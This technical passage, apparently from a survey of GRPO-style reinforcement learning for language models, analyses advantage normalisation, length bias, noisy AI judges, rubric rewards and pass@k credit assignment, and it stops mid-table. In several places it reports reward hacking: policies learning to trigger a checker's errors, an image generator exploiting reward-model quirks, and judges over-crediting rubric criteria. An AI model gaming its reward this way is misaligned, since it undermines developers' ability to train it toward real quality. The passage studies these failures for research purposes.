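The original GRPO loss averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group. In a group with two correct responses out of eight, the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58, and each token receives its response's advantage divided by the number of tokens:

| Credit per token | 100-token response | 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +0.0173 | +0.00173 |
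| Incorrect | −0.0058 | −0.00058 |

The long wrong answer gets a tenth of the short one's penalty per token. The total over its tokens is still −0.58, but that does not make up for the smaller penalty on each token. REINFORCE applies the full advantage to every token, however long the response, so dividing by length reduces the push against the long response to a tenth of the push against the short one.

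Training then behaves as if each response's reward were its advantage divided by its length. A wrong answer is penalised less if it is longer, and a correct answer is rewarded more if it is shorter. Unlike dividing by the standard deviation, dividing by length changes the direction of a prompt's average gradient, so adjusting the learning rate cannot compensate for it.

Dr. GRPO divides by a fixed number instead, such as the maximum response length. Liu and colleagues compared it with GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics. Under GRPO, responses kept growing after the reward began to level off. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made incorrect responses to test questions substantially shorter, with similar accuracy. Liu and colleagues removed both of GRPO's divisions at once, but only one depends on length, so it is reasonable to attribute the difference in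 length to that one.

*RL in Name Only?* (2025) adds evidence that wrong answers drive the growth. With a simpler fine-tuning method, training on both correct and incorrect responses led to longer outputs than training on correct ones alone. Liu and colleagues also found that five open-source implementations of PPO divide by response length, although the published formula does not include this step. They suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

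Length bias may explain less of the growth in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses, which became longer as training went on. Liu and colleagues compared its answers to 500 mathematics questions with those of its base model. The average incorrect answer grew from 1,039 characters to 8,206, and the average correct one from 621 to 4,965. Both grew about eightfold, whereas length bias should lengthen incorrect answers more. The comparison is rough because the questions that the trained model still gets wrong are harder. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, recommends switching to Dr. GRPO when responses lengthen but accuracy does not improve. This is a sensible test because longer reasoning can also be useful.

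### Groups in which every score is the same

When the success rate on a prompt is 5%, all the responses earn the same reward in 66% of groups of eight, and the prompt then contributes nothing. Successful training makes such groups more common. As the success rate on a prompt climbs from 50% to 95% and then 99%, their share rises from under 1% to 66% and then 92%.

On Big-Math, the solve rates of Llama-3.1-8B imply the following:

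| Group size | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent groups | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

Larger groups will not eliminate part of the remainder. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on all 64 attempts and 4.0% on none, though it would presumably solve some of that 4.0% with more attempts.

DAPO (Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization), a 2025 variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. If every prompt had a success rate of 5%, it would draw about three groups, or 24 responses, for each group it kept. This makes the gradient steadier because every group in the batch contributes to it.

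The effect of discarding groups on the balance between easy and hard prompts depends on what the software replaces them with. Drawing a fresh prompt leaves the relative weights of prompts unchanged, because the discarded groups contributed nothing. Redrawing the same prompt until the group contains both successes and failures triples the influence of a prompt with a 5% success rate and barely affects one at 50%. The simulation in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO* resampled groups with identical rewards and needed 3.5 times as many samples. Hard prompts improved fastest under this scheme, as expected given their extra samples and weight.

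Other work from 2026 examines this loss of signal, often called advantage collapse. Mishra and colleagues show that, before any division, the variance of the advantages is $(G-1)/G$ times the variance of the rewards, so the advantages shrink as a prompt's rewards become more uniform. Dividing by the standard deviation restores them to full size in any group with mixed rewards, but they remain zero when all the rewards are equal. Ge and colleagues therefore sample prompts in proportion to the recent standard deviation of their rewards, so that training stops drawing solved prompts. On a training set that was already largely solved, this gave a small improvement, whereas changing the divisor had made no clear difference.

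### Is the group advantage biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, argue that the group method gives too little credit for solving hard prompts. They consider only mixed groups, because silent ones produce no update. A mixed group of eight contains at least one success, so its mean is at least 0.125 even if the true success rate is 5%. The expected mean is

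$$\frac{p-p^G}{1-p^G-(1-p)^G}=\frac{0.05}{0.337}=0.149$$

or about three times the true rate. With a baseline this high, a correct answer looks less surprising than it is. On easy prompts the baseline is too low, and wrong answers get too small a penalty. When the true success rate is below $1/G$, every mixed group underestimates the advantage.

The calculation is correct, but silent groups belong in the average too. For a success rate of 5% and groups of eight, before any division by the standard deviation, the full accounts are:

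| | Correct response | Incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| True advantage | +0.950 | −0.050 |
| Average credit in mixed groups | +0.831 | −0.145 |
| Chance that its group is mixed | almost 100% | 30% |
| Average credit over all groups | +0.831 | −0.044 |

Incorrect responses get nearly three times the proper penalty in mixed groups and no penalty in all-wrong groups, where most of them occur. Over all groups, both correct and incorrect responses receive on average exactly 87.5% of their true advantage. This factor, $(G-1)/G$, arises because the group mean includes the response's own reward, and it is the same for every prompt. Under RLOO, a correct response to this prompt gets an average of +0.95 even within mixed groups.

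The average gradient is therefore rescaled but keeps its direction. This also holds among mixed groups alone. Silent groups contribute zero, so a prompt's average gradient over all groups is its average over mixed groups multiplied by the chance that a group is mixed, and multiplying by a positive number doesn't change a gradient's direction. Yang and colleagues themselves state that the average error is zero when silent groups are included. Using a different argument, Zhou and colleagues prove a compatible result, that the group gradient approaches the one a perfect critic of the prompt's value would give.

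If the true success rate were known, dividing by the standard deviation would give a correct response to a prompt with a 5% success rate a credit of 0.95/0.218, or 4.4. In groups of eight it gets 2.3 on average, because the estimated standard deviation is too large whenever the group is mixed. Hard prompts therefore get less weight than under the arcsine objective, but still more than medium prompts relative to plain accuracy.

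Yang and colleagues propose a correction, History-Aware Adaptive Difficulty Weighting (HA-DW), which compares a group's success rate with a running estimate of the model's overall rate. On harder prompts it increases the credit for correct answers and reduces the penalty for wrong ones, and on easier prompts it does the reverse. They added it to GRPO, GSPO and DAPO on three models, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose in all nine comparisons, by 0.9 to 2.9 points. When they broke down one model's results by difficulty, accuracy rose 3.4 points on hard problems and changed little on the rest.

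These gains do not require a biased gradient. If the running estimate is held fixed, HA-DW assigns credit according to whether a response is correct and how many others in its group are correct. By Davis and Recht's formula, such a rule can only change how much each prompt counts, apart from the effects of clipping and length division. The results are therefore evidence that weighting difficulty differently can help. The same tables suggest that discarding groups whose responses are all correct or all wrong helps less, since DAPO, which also includes other changes, scored only 0.3 to 1.1 points above GRPO.

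### Advantage symmetry

Yu and colleagues argue that making credit and blame cancel out within each group keeps the model from exploring. Their proof treats each possible response as a separate option with its own adjustable score. In that setting, an update whose credits sum to zero leaves the scores of all unsampled options unchanged, including correct answers the model has yet to find. A real language model uses the same weights for all responses, so an update also changes the probabilities of unsampled responses, and the proof describes at most a tendency.

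They tested the idea by breaking the balance, multiplying or dividing the credit of correct responses by ten in groups of eight on competition mathematics. Multiplying it made the model's outputs less varied and lowered pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, at large $k$. Dividing it kept the outputs varied and gave a higher pass@k than GRPO at every $k$ up to 256, but training could become unstable later.

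This intervention also changed the difficulty weighting. With very large groups, GRPO gives prompts with success rates of 10% and 90% the same weight, 3.3. Dividing the positive credits by ten changes these weights to 0.63 and 3.03, so easy prompts count almost five times as much as hard ones. Multiplying by ten gives 30.3 and 6.3. The effect on variety is still plausible, because individual updates differ even when the average direction does not. Updates that mostly raise the probability of whichever correct answer the model sampled can make early favourites increasingly dominant, while updates that mostly lower the probability of wrong answers spread it to alternatives.

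A second experiment varied the difficulty weighting directly. Extra weight on hard prompts worked best on AIME 2025, the hardest test, while extra weight on easy prompts gave slightly better single-attempt results on the two easier tests. During training, the easy-focused run improved fastest at first, but the hard-focused run later overtook it.

Yu and colleagues combined these findings in A-GRAE (Asymmetric Group Relative Advantage Estimation). It weakens the credit of correct responses early in training and moves the emphasis from easy to hard prompts as the average reward rises. They compared it with W-REINFORCE, an earlier method that also weakens the credit of correct responses. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in percent, were:

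| Test and number of attempts | Untrained | GRPO | W-REINFORCE | GRPO with A-GRAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 1 | 63.4 | 76.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| MATH, 256 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 |
| AIME 2025, 1 | 6.1 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 11.3 |
| AIME 2025, 256 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| AMC23, 1 | 40.6 | 60.2 | 62.0 | 62.6 |
| AMC23, 256 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |

GRPO made the model much better with a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the model was no better, and on two tests it was worse. Both asymmetric methods recovered most or all of that loss. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the ten-point gain there amounts to three more problems solved. A-GRAE did no better than the simpler W-REINFORCE with 256 attempts, and scored only 0.6 to 1.7 points higher with one.

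## What changes when a person or an AI judge supplies the reward?

A verifier usually returns 1 or 0, so rewards within a group differ only when some responses pass and others fail. Reward models return graded scores, and two equally good responses almost never get exactly the same score. If four answers score 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703, the standard deviation is about 0.0011, and GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four answers scored 0, 1, 2 and 3 get the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. Implementations usually add a small constant to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.0001 would only reduce the largest advantage from 1.34 to 1.23.

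### Noise at full strength

If the third decimal place reflects real quality, the ranking is right and only the size of the update is questionable. If it reflects the judge's inconsistency, the update reinforces an arbitrary answer. Treat each score as true quality plus an independent error, with standard deviations $s$ and $n$ within the group. The share of the credit's variance that comes from quality is then

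$$\frac{s^2}{s^2+n^2}$$

This is one half when the two spreads are equal and one tenth when the error is three times as large.

GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, which doesn't change the share of credit that comes from judging error because it scales quality and error alike. But the division gives a group of near-ties, whose credit is mostly noise, as much weight as a group with an obvious winner. Dropping the division or using a batch-wide divisor prevents this, and also keeps small length penalties from getting too much weight.

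AI judges produce such near-ties. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings of each response, using different random seeds. The ratings varied from seed to seed and clustered near the top of the scale. Responses labelled "chosen" in preference data nearly always scored high, often above 8 out of 10, and those labelled "rejected" scored only slightly lower.

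Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ArenaRL*, studied the same problem in agents that plan trips and write research reports. For one example query, they scored a group of trajectories repeatedly and found that the judge's noise was about as large as the spread of scores within the group. That spread came from a single round of scoring, so it already included the noise, and little of it could reflect real differences in quality. They expect the problem to grow during training, as the policy improves and its responses become more alike.

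Exact ties in a judge's scores do less harm than near-ties. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) multiplies the judge's score by a reward for successful execution. It proves that when the judge gives every response in a group the same score, that score does not affect the ranking, so credit depends on execution alone.

### Scoring by comparison

Instead of asking for a mark, a developer can ask the judge which of two responses is better. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, did this for an image generator, FLUX.1-dev, with eight images per prompt. When they trained it on ordinary reward-model scores, the scores kept rising while the images deteriorated. One reward model pushed the images towards an unnatural darkness, and another towards garish colours. They then had a different reward model compare every pair of images in the group, and used each image's win rate as its reward:

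$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf 1(y_i\succ y_j)$$

On a benchmark of 600 prompts that the same team built, the generator scored 61.3 before training, 63.6 after training with the best ordinary reward, and 69.5 after training with win rates.

The paper attributes the improvement largely to the wider spread of win rates, which avoids dividing by a tiny number, but this can't be the whole explanation. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and GRPO turns these into −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Four nearly identical images therefore get the same credits as before.

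Win rates limit the effect of an extreme score. Suppose four responses score 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 and 0.90, the last because it exploits a quirk of the reward model. Their GRPO advantages are −0.70, −0.58, −0.45 and +1.73. With win rates, the last response's advantage falls to +1.34 and the third's rises to +0.45, so training reinforces the quirk less.

Wang, Li and colleagues ran an ablation that helps to separate the causes. They kept the original reward model but converted its scores into win rates. This substantially reduced the drift towards darkness but raised the benchmark score only from 63.6 to 64.3. Switching to the reward model that compares images directly added the remaining 5.1 points. Most of the benchmark gain therefore seems to come from better judgements, while the change of objective mainly protects against exploitation. The method still scored 67.9 when the researchers flipped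 10% of the comparisons at random.

Text judges show a similar advantage for comparison. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested two AI judges, and both ordered items more accurately by comparing them than by scoring them. The stronger judge ranked better than the weaker one but scored worse, because it gave so many items either 0 or 9 that half the pairs it had to separate were tied. Its rankings almost never tied. But when the true difference between items was small, every format was close to chance. A forced ranking of near-equal responses is therefore mostly random, and group normalisation still gives it full weight.

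A group of eight has 28 pairs to compare, and a group of 16 has 120. In the image experiments, comparing every pair raised the time spent on rewards from 3 to 7 seconds per update with groups of eight, and from 5 to 22 seconds with groups of 16. A long agent trajectory takes much more reading than an image, so Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a knockout tournament. The judge first compares each trajectory with a reference that the policy produces by always choosing its most probable token. These results are used to seed the tournament so that strong trajectories don't eliminate each other early. The procedure needs about 30 comparisons for a group of 16, and the judge sees each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

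They report that the tournament estimates advantages almost as accurately as comparing every pair, and that the resulting agents outperform ones trained with GRPO and GSPO. *ArenaFlow* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the best of $N$ trajectories a reward of 1 and the worst 0, spaces the rest evenly between them, and then normalises the rewards within the group. Other researchers have applied relative rewards to writing. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter base model on creative writing with a pairwise reward model, and *GOPO* (2026) reports that training with ranked rewards reached higher scores than GRPO at earlier checkpoints.

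### What a wrong verdict costs

A judge can also pass a bad response or fail a good one. In a group of eight with two correct responses, a single wrong verdict changes the credit of all eight:

| Verdicts | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| No error | +1.73 each | −0.58 each |
| One incorrect response accepted | +1.29 each | +1.29 for the accepted one, −0.77 for the other five |
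| One correct response rejected | +2.65 for the accepted one, −0.38 for the rejected one | −0.38 each |

Groups that should contribute nothing to the update are especially vulnerable to judge errors. If all eight responses are wrong and the judge accepts one, that response gets +2.65, the largest credit possible in a group of eight.

Averaged over many groups, random errors mostly weaken the signal. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that with very large groups the gap between the average credit of correct and incorrect responses is

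$$\frac{J}{\sigma},\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

Here $\rho^+$ is the share of incorrect responses that the judge accepts, $\rho^-$ is the share of correct ones that it rejects, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards the judge hands out. For an error rate of 10%, the formula gives these gaps:

| Success rate | No errors | 10% of incorrect responses accepted | 10% of correct responses rejected |
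|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.56 | 4.34 |

On the hard prompt, wrong acceptances outnumber correct answers by almost two to one and reduce the gap by 44%, while wrong rejections reduce it by only 5%. On a prompt that the model solves 95% of the time, the two effects swap. Wrong acceptances should therefore do more damage when training concentrates on problems the model rarely solves.

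In experiments, wrong acceptances usually reduce accuracy more than wrong rejections. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO and added errors to the rewards. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell from 48.4% to 47.8% with 10% wrong rejections and to 46.8% with 10% wrong acceptances.

Rad and colleagues predict that whenever $J$ is positive, training eventually reaches the same accuracy as with a perfect judge, only more slowly. At $J=0$ the policy drifts, and below zero it learns to be wrong. Their coding experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model reproduced the boundary at zero. But training runs end, so a slower run may finish with lower accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that at $J=0.3$ the model in Rad and colleagues' experiments scored 16.0 when most errors were wrong rejections and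 14.6 when most were wrong acceptances, compared with 20.8 without errors.

The harm from errors also depends on whether they affect whole groups of responses or individual responses. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on short Python problems and inverted 10% of the test results. The best validation score was 0.891 when they inverted results for whole groups and 0.864 when they inverted results for individual responses, compared with 0.900 without errors and 0.487 before training.

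Inverting the rewards for a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $p$, the average advantage is the true one multiplied by $1-2p$, which is 0.8 when $p$ is 10%. Inverting the rewards for single responses can instead scramble the ranking within a group. The comparison is suggestive but small, with six runs for whole groups, two for single responses and 90 validation problems.

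Random errors are easier to handle because the policy cannot learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. In one controlled arithmetic study they review, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing a certain word, and accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% in a clean run. Group comparison speeds up this process because as soon as one response triggers the error, it scores higher than the incorrect responses in its group that don't, and training makes the trigger more common.

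Adding more judges may not solve this problem. Another study in the survey found that nine frontier AI judges made such similar mistakes that together they were worth about two independent votes. Averaging their scores would reduce random noise but not shared bias.

If developers know the error rates, they can try to correct for them. Replacing each reward $r$ with $(r-\rho^+)/J$ has no effect in GRPO, because normalisation cancels the subtraction of a constant and division by a positive number. Researchers therefore apply corrections after normalising. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates a reward model's error rates from a small labelled sample. On a programming benchmark, its correction raised accuracy from 9.0% to 10.5% for one small model and from 8.6% to 8.7% for another. The method assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct, so it does not protect against errors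 that the policy has learned to trigger.

### Several rewards at once

Developers often want a response to be correct, short and in the right format, and the usual approach is to add the rewards and normalise the total within each group. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can erase differences in how many rewards a response earned. For example, with two responses per group and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, the totals might be 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another. GRPO assigns advantages of −1 and +1 in both groups, although only the second group's better response earned both rewards.

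Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO) normalises each reward within the group and then adds the results. The second group now gets −2 and +2, and the first still gets −1 and +1. A final normalisation over the whole batch keeps the updates from growing with the number of rewards.

The method also changes credit within a group. Consider four responses to a hard problem:

| Response | Correct | Short | Total | GRPO | GDPO before batch step |
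|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.73 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.58 | +0.42 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.73 | −1.58 |

GRPO gives the only correct answer the same advantage as the two that are merely short. GDPO gives it a larger advantage because correctness is rarer than shortness in this group, so the correctness reward has a smaller standard deviation and each success counts for more.

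GDPO doesn't separate every combination of rewards. When two of three responses earn only the first reward and the third earns only the second, each response's second reward is one minus its first. With equal weights, the two normalised rewards therefore cancel, and all three advantages are zero. The GDPO paper describes this example but states that the advantages are non-zero.

Separate normalisation also fixes a problem of scale. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn music into programs, points out that when rewards are summed before normalisation, the one with the largest variance can dominate the advantage, even if the developer wanted several to count. GDPO gives each reward equal variance, but this reintroduces the near-tie problem for each reward separately. A politeness score that varies only in the third decimal place would get as much weight as correctness.

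In tool-use training with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 81% correctly formatted outputs over five runs, compared with 30.2% and 76% for GRPO. Removing the standard deviation from GRPO also distinguishes reward totals of 1 and 2, but in this experiment the model trained that way never learned the format.

In their mathematics experiments, Liu, Dong and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers and for keeping responses to at most 4,000 tokens. On AIME, their smallest model scored 29.8% before training, 29.4% after training with GDPO and 23.1% after training with GRPO. GDPO thus kept accuracy almost unchanged while cutting the share of overlong responses from 91.5% to 6.5%. For the two larger models, GRPO was slightly more accurate than GDPO on some of the other tests.

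Changing the reward weights was a poor way to set priorities. Reducing the weight on the length reward to three quarters or one half barely affected how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the limit, because brevity was much easier to learn than correctness. Giving that reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

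### Rubric rewards

A rubric turns one vague judgement into a list of specific ones. For each prompt, someone writes criteria and assigns weights, and an AI judge decides whether a response meets each criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents a verifier as the special case of a rubric with one criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the judgements as follows:

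$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, negative for faults, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds. The result lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user describes chest pain. The rubric gives 5 points for advising an emergency call, 3 for explaining the warning signs and −4 for recommending an unsafe drug. With totals rescaled from the range −4 to 8 to the range 0 to 1, a response that only advises the call scores 0.75, one that only explains the signs scores 0.58, and one that does both but also recommends the drug scores 0.67. In a group of these three, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.22, −1.22 and 0, respectively, so training doesn't discourage the dangerous answer. Awarding the positive points only when the response avoids the drug would prevent this, as the conditional length reward did for brevity.

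A criterion affects the credit only if the responses differ on it. A long rubric may therefore provide little signal once the model reliably meets most of it. The sum also gives the same credit to two responses that meet different criteria of equal weight, a weakness that GDPO addresses.

Rubrics make reinforcement learning possible where no answer key exists, and they can also supplement an answer key where there is one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that penalises spurious reasoning steps in mathematics, which checking only the final answer would miss.

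Errors can come from the judge or from the rubric. According to Gupta and Joshi, a weak judge in the *Reward Hacking* study wrongly accepted 10.3% of medical criteria and 19.8% of science criteria, measured against a panel of frontier models. During medical training with this judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response did not meet rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge prevented this trend. Even so, judges that did not see the rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, which suggests that the rubric left out important qualities. *Rubrics as Rewards* found that models trained with rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on a health benchmark, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with one.

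### When people disagree

So far, a wrong judgement has meant one that differs from a response's true score, but people can also disagree because they want different things. Even then, a reward model fitted to their pooled choices with the Bradley–Terry formula gives each response a single number.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If every pair appears equally often, A wins 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, for an average of 70%. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most annotators prefer A to B. Without C in the data, A would come first. The paper proposes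 predicting a range of scores for each response instead of one number, to make disagreement visible.

A response's win rate within its group is also its Borda count over the sampled responses. If the judges have different preferences, a response's credit can depend on which weaker alternatives the policy happened to sample.

Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sort users into clusters with similar tastes. Their method, P-GRPO, replaces the group's mean and standard deviation with running statistics for the user's cluster $p$:

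$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p}$$

They argue that GRPO mixes the rewards of different users and so favours the majority. By their own formulas, however, each group contains responses to one prompt for one user, so the group mean doesn't mix users. Replacing it with $\mu_p$ shifts every response's credit by the same amount, which has little effect on the average gradient. The new divisor matters more. It is the same for all prompts in a cluster, so small reward differences on a single prompt stay small, as they do with batch-wide division. Because each cluster has its own divisor, clusters with widely varying rewards still don't outweigh the others.

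An 8-billion-parameter model trained with P-GRPO to predict which film a user would watch next reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for GRPO. The gap between the best-served and worst-served clusters of users narrowed slightly, from 12.5 to 11.3 points. Elsewhere, the P-GRPO paper reports a smaller accuracy gain, from 63.8% to 65.8%. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the benefit, so the clusters must capture real differences between users. The text-generation tests rewarded similarity to existing reviews and descriptions, so they provide only indirect evidence about disagreement between annotators.

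Credit can be misassigned when different people rate responses in the same group. Suppose a strict rater, whose average mark is 4, gives one response a 5, and a generous rater, whose average is 8, gives another a 7. GRPO reinforces the second response, although it scored below its rater's average and the first scored above its rater's average. Comparing each mark with that rater's own average reverses the credit. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) identifies this kind of bias in pooled baselines and reduces it with reference points for individual users.

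No baseline can help if two users want opposite answers to the same prompt and the prompt contains no information about who is asking. The policy then gives both users the same response probabilities, so training can at best find a compromise.

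## How is credit shared when the reward belongs to the whole group?

A developer who can offer several answers at once doesn't have to compromise between users who want different things. *ShapE-GRPO* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weekend trip near Seattle. Three national parks may each be popular, but someone who dislikes the outdoors will reject all three. Replacing one park with a factory tour gives more people at least one option they like, even if the tour is less popular than any of the parks.

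The same applies when a model can make several attempts at a problem and a verifier can pick out the correct one. The usual measure is pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts succeeds. For graded scores, the usual measure is max@k, the expected score of the best of $k$ attempts. Some developers also reward variety for its own sake.

Scoring responses one at a time can work against all of these goals. Suppose 60% of requests need approach A, 40% need approach B, and the policy cannot tell from the prompt which is which. Approach A earns more reward on average, so training pushes the policy to choose it every time. It then succeeds on 60% of requests, however many attempts it makes. A policy that randomly chose A 60% of the time and B otherwise would succeed on only 52% of requests with one attempt, but on 76% with two.

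### Two ways to divide one reward

Suppose four responses together earn a reward of 1 if at least one is correct and 0 otherwise. The simplest rule gives all four the same reward, but wrong responses then get credit whenever the group includes a correct one. Ai and colleagues call this free-riding, and *RSPO* (2025) calls it hitchhiking.

Leave-one-out credit is the score of the set minus the score it would have without the response:

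$$D_i=v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$$

Here $N$ is the whole group and $v$ is the score of a set. Researchers who study teams of learning agents call this a difference reward, and *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies it to teams of language-model agents. The difference reward differs from RLOO's leave-one-out baseline.

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, the study of how partners might divide what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. Imagine the responses joining the group one at a time in random order. A response's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the score when it joins:

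$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(G-|S|-1)!}{G!}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

For a group of four, each correct response gets the following credit, and incorrect ones get nothing:

| Correct responses in the group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out credit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

When a set has two correct responses, it would still succeed if either one were removed, so both get zero leave-one-out credit. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) calls this mutual masking. Under the Shapley value, the first correct response to join the set adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets one half.

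Exact Shapley values generally require the score of every subset, which means 16 subsets for a group of four and 65,536 for a group of 16. Leave-one-out credit needs only $G+1$ scores for a group of $G$. Ai and colleagues use a shortcut for Shapley values when a set's score equals that of its best member. If three suggestions score 5, 4 and 3, the first gets the full point between 5 and 4, the first two split the point between 4 and 3 equally, and all three split the remaining 3 points equally. Their credits are 2.5, 1.5 and 1.

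The Shapley value looks fairer, but the two rules train the policy towards different goals. The score without response $i$ does not depend on that response, so it is a valid baseline. Leave-one-out credit in a group of four therefore follows the gradient of pass@4 exactly, on average. The Shapley value averages over positions in the joining order, and a response that joins in position $m$ gets its leave-one-out credit in a group of $m$. Working through the average shows that Shapley credit follows the gradient of

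$$\text{pass@1}+\tfrac12\,\text{pass@2}+\tfrac13\,\text{pass@3}+\tfrac14\,\text{pass@4}$$

On a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time, leave-one-out credit gives improvement a weight of 0.004 and the Shapley value gives it 1.11, compared with 1 in ordinary training. The zeros in the table are therefore correct if only pass@4 matters. A developer who also cares about single attempts has a reason to prefer the Shapley value.

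### A reward for each response

Leave-one-out credit on the whole group ties $k$ to the group size, so a group of 16 can only train for pass@16. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, remove this restriction by averaging over smaller sets. From $n$ sampled responses, take every subset of size $k$ and give it a reward of 1 if it contains a correct response. Each subset is a fair sample of $k$ attempts, so multiplying its reward by the sum of its members' log-probability gradients gives an unbiased estimate of the pass@k gradient. The average over all subsets is also unbiased. Collecting the terms for response $i$ gives its reward, which is the number of successful subsets that contain it divided by the number of all subsets:

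$$r_i=\begin{cases}\dfrac{k}{n}&\text{if correct}\\[2ex]\dfrac{k}{n}\left[1-\dbinom{n-1-c}{k-1}\Big/\dbinom{n-1}{k-1}\right]&\text{if incorrect}\end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the number of correct responses. A correct response belongs to $k/n$ of all subsets, and all of those subsets succeed. A subset containing an incorrect response succeeds only if it also contains a correct one, and the bracketed term is the probability that it does.

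With four responses, one of them correct, and $k=2$, there are six pairs. The correct response is in three of them, all successful, so its reward is 3/6, or 1/2. Each incorrect response is in one successful pair, so its reward is 1/6.

These positive rewards for wrong answers are a form of free-riding, which *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) also points out. These rewards cancel on average but add noise, so in their experiments Walder and Karkhanis subtract the score that each subset would have without the response. This averages leave-one-out credit over all subsets. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, note that these credits are never negative, so they still don't sum to zero. Subtracting the average credit of the other responses would bias the gradient, because those credits already depend on whether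 response $i$ is correct. Their method, MaxPO, instead compares the success rates of subsets with and without the response.

For four responses and $k=2$, on the same scale, the three versions give these credits to correct and incorrect responses:

| Correct responses in the group | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 1/2 and 1/6 | 1/2 and 1/3 | 1/2 and 1/2 |
| Averaged leave-one-out credit | 1/2 and 0 | 1/3 and 0 | 1/6 and 0 |
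| MaxPO | 1/2 and −1/6 | 1/6 and −1/6 | 0 and 0 |

All three versions have the same average gradient. For example, if exactly one of the other three responses is correct, a correct response gets 1/3 more credit than an incorrect one under every version. The versions differ in how noisy their gradients are. In training runs with a 3-billion-parameter model, Takashiro and colleagues found that MaxPO ended with 77.4% less gradient variance than averaged leave-one-out credit, by an approximate measure. MaxPO's pass@256 was also 2.4% higher on that model and 5.2% higher on a 7-billion-parameter one.

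### Does pass@k training cost single-attempt accuracy?

Walder and Karkhanis trained two models with 16 responses per prompt, either for single attempts or for pass@8. The tests covered mathematics, programming and an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the model must infer a rule from example grids. Each cell gives the percentage solved with one attempt and with 16:

| Model and test | Trained for single attempts | Trained for pass@8 |
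|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2 and 42.6 | 20.7 and 48.4 |
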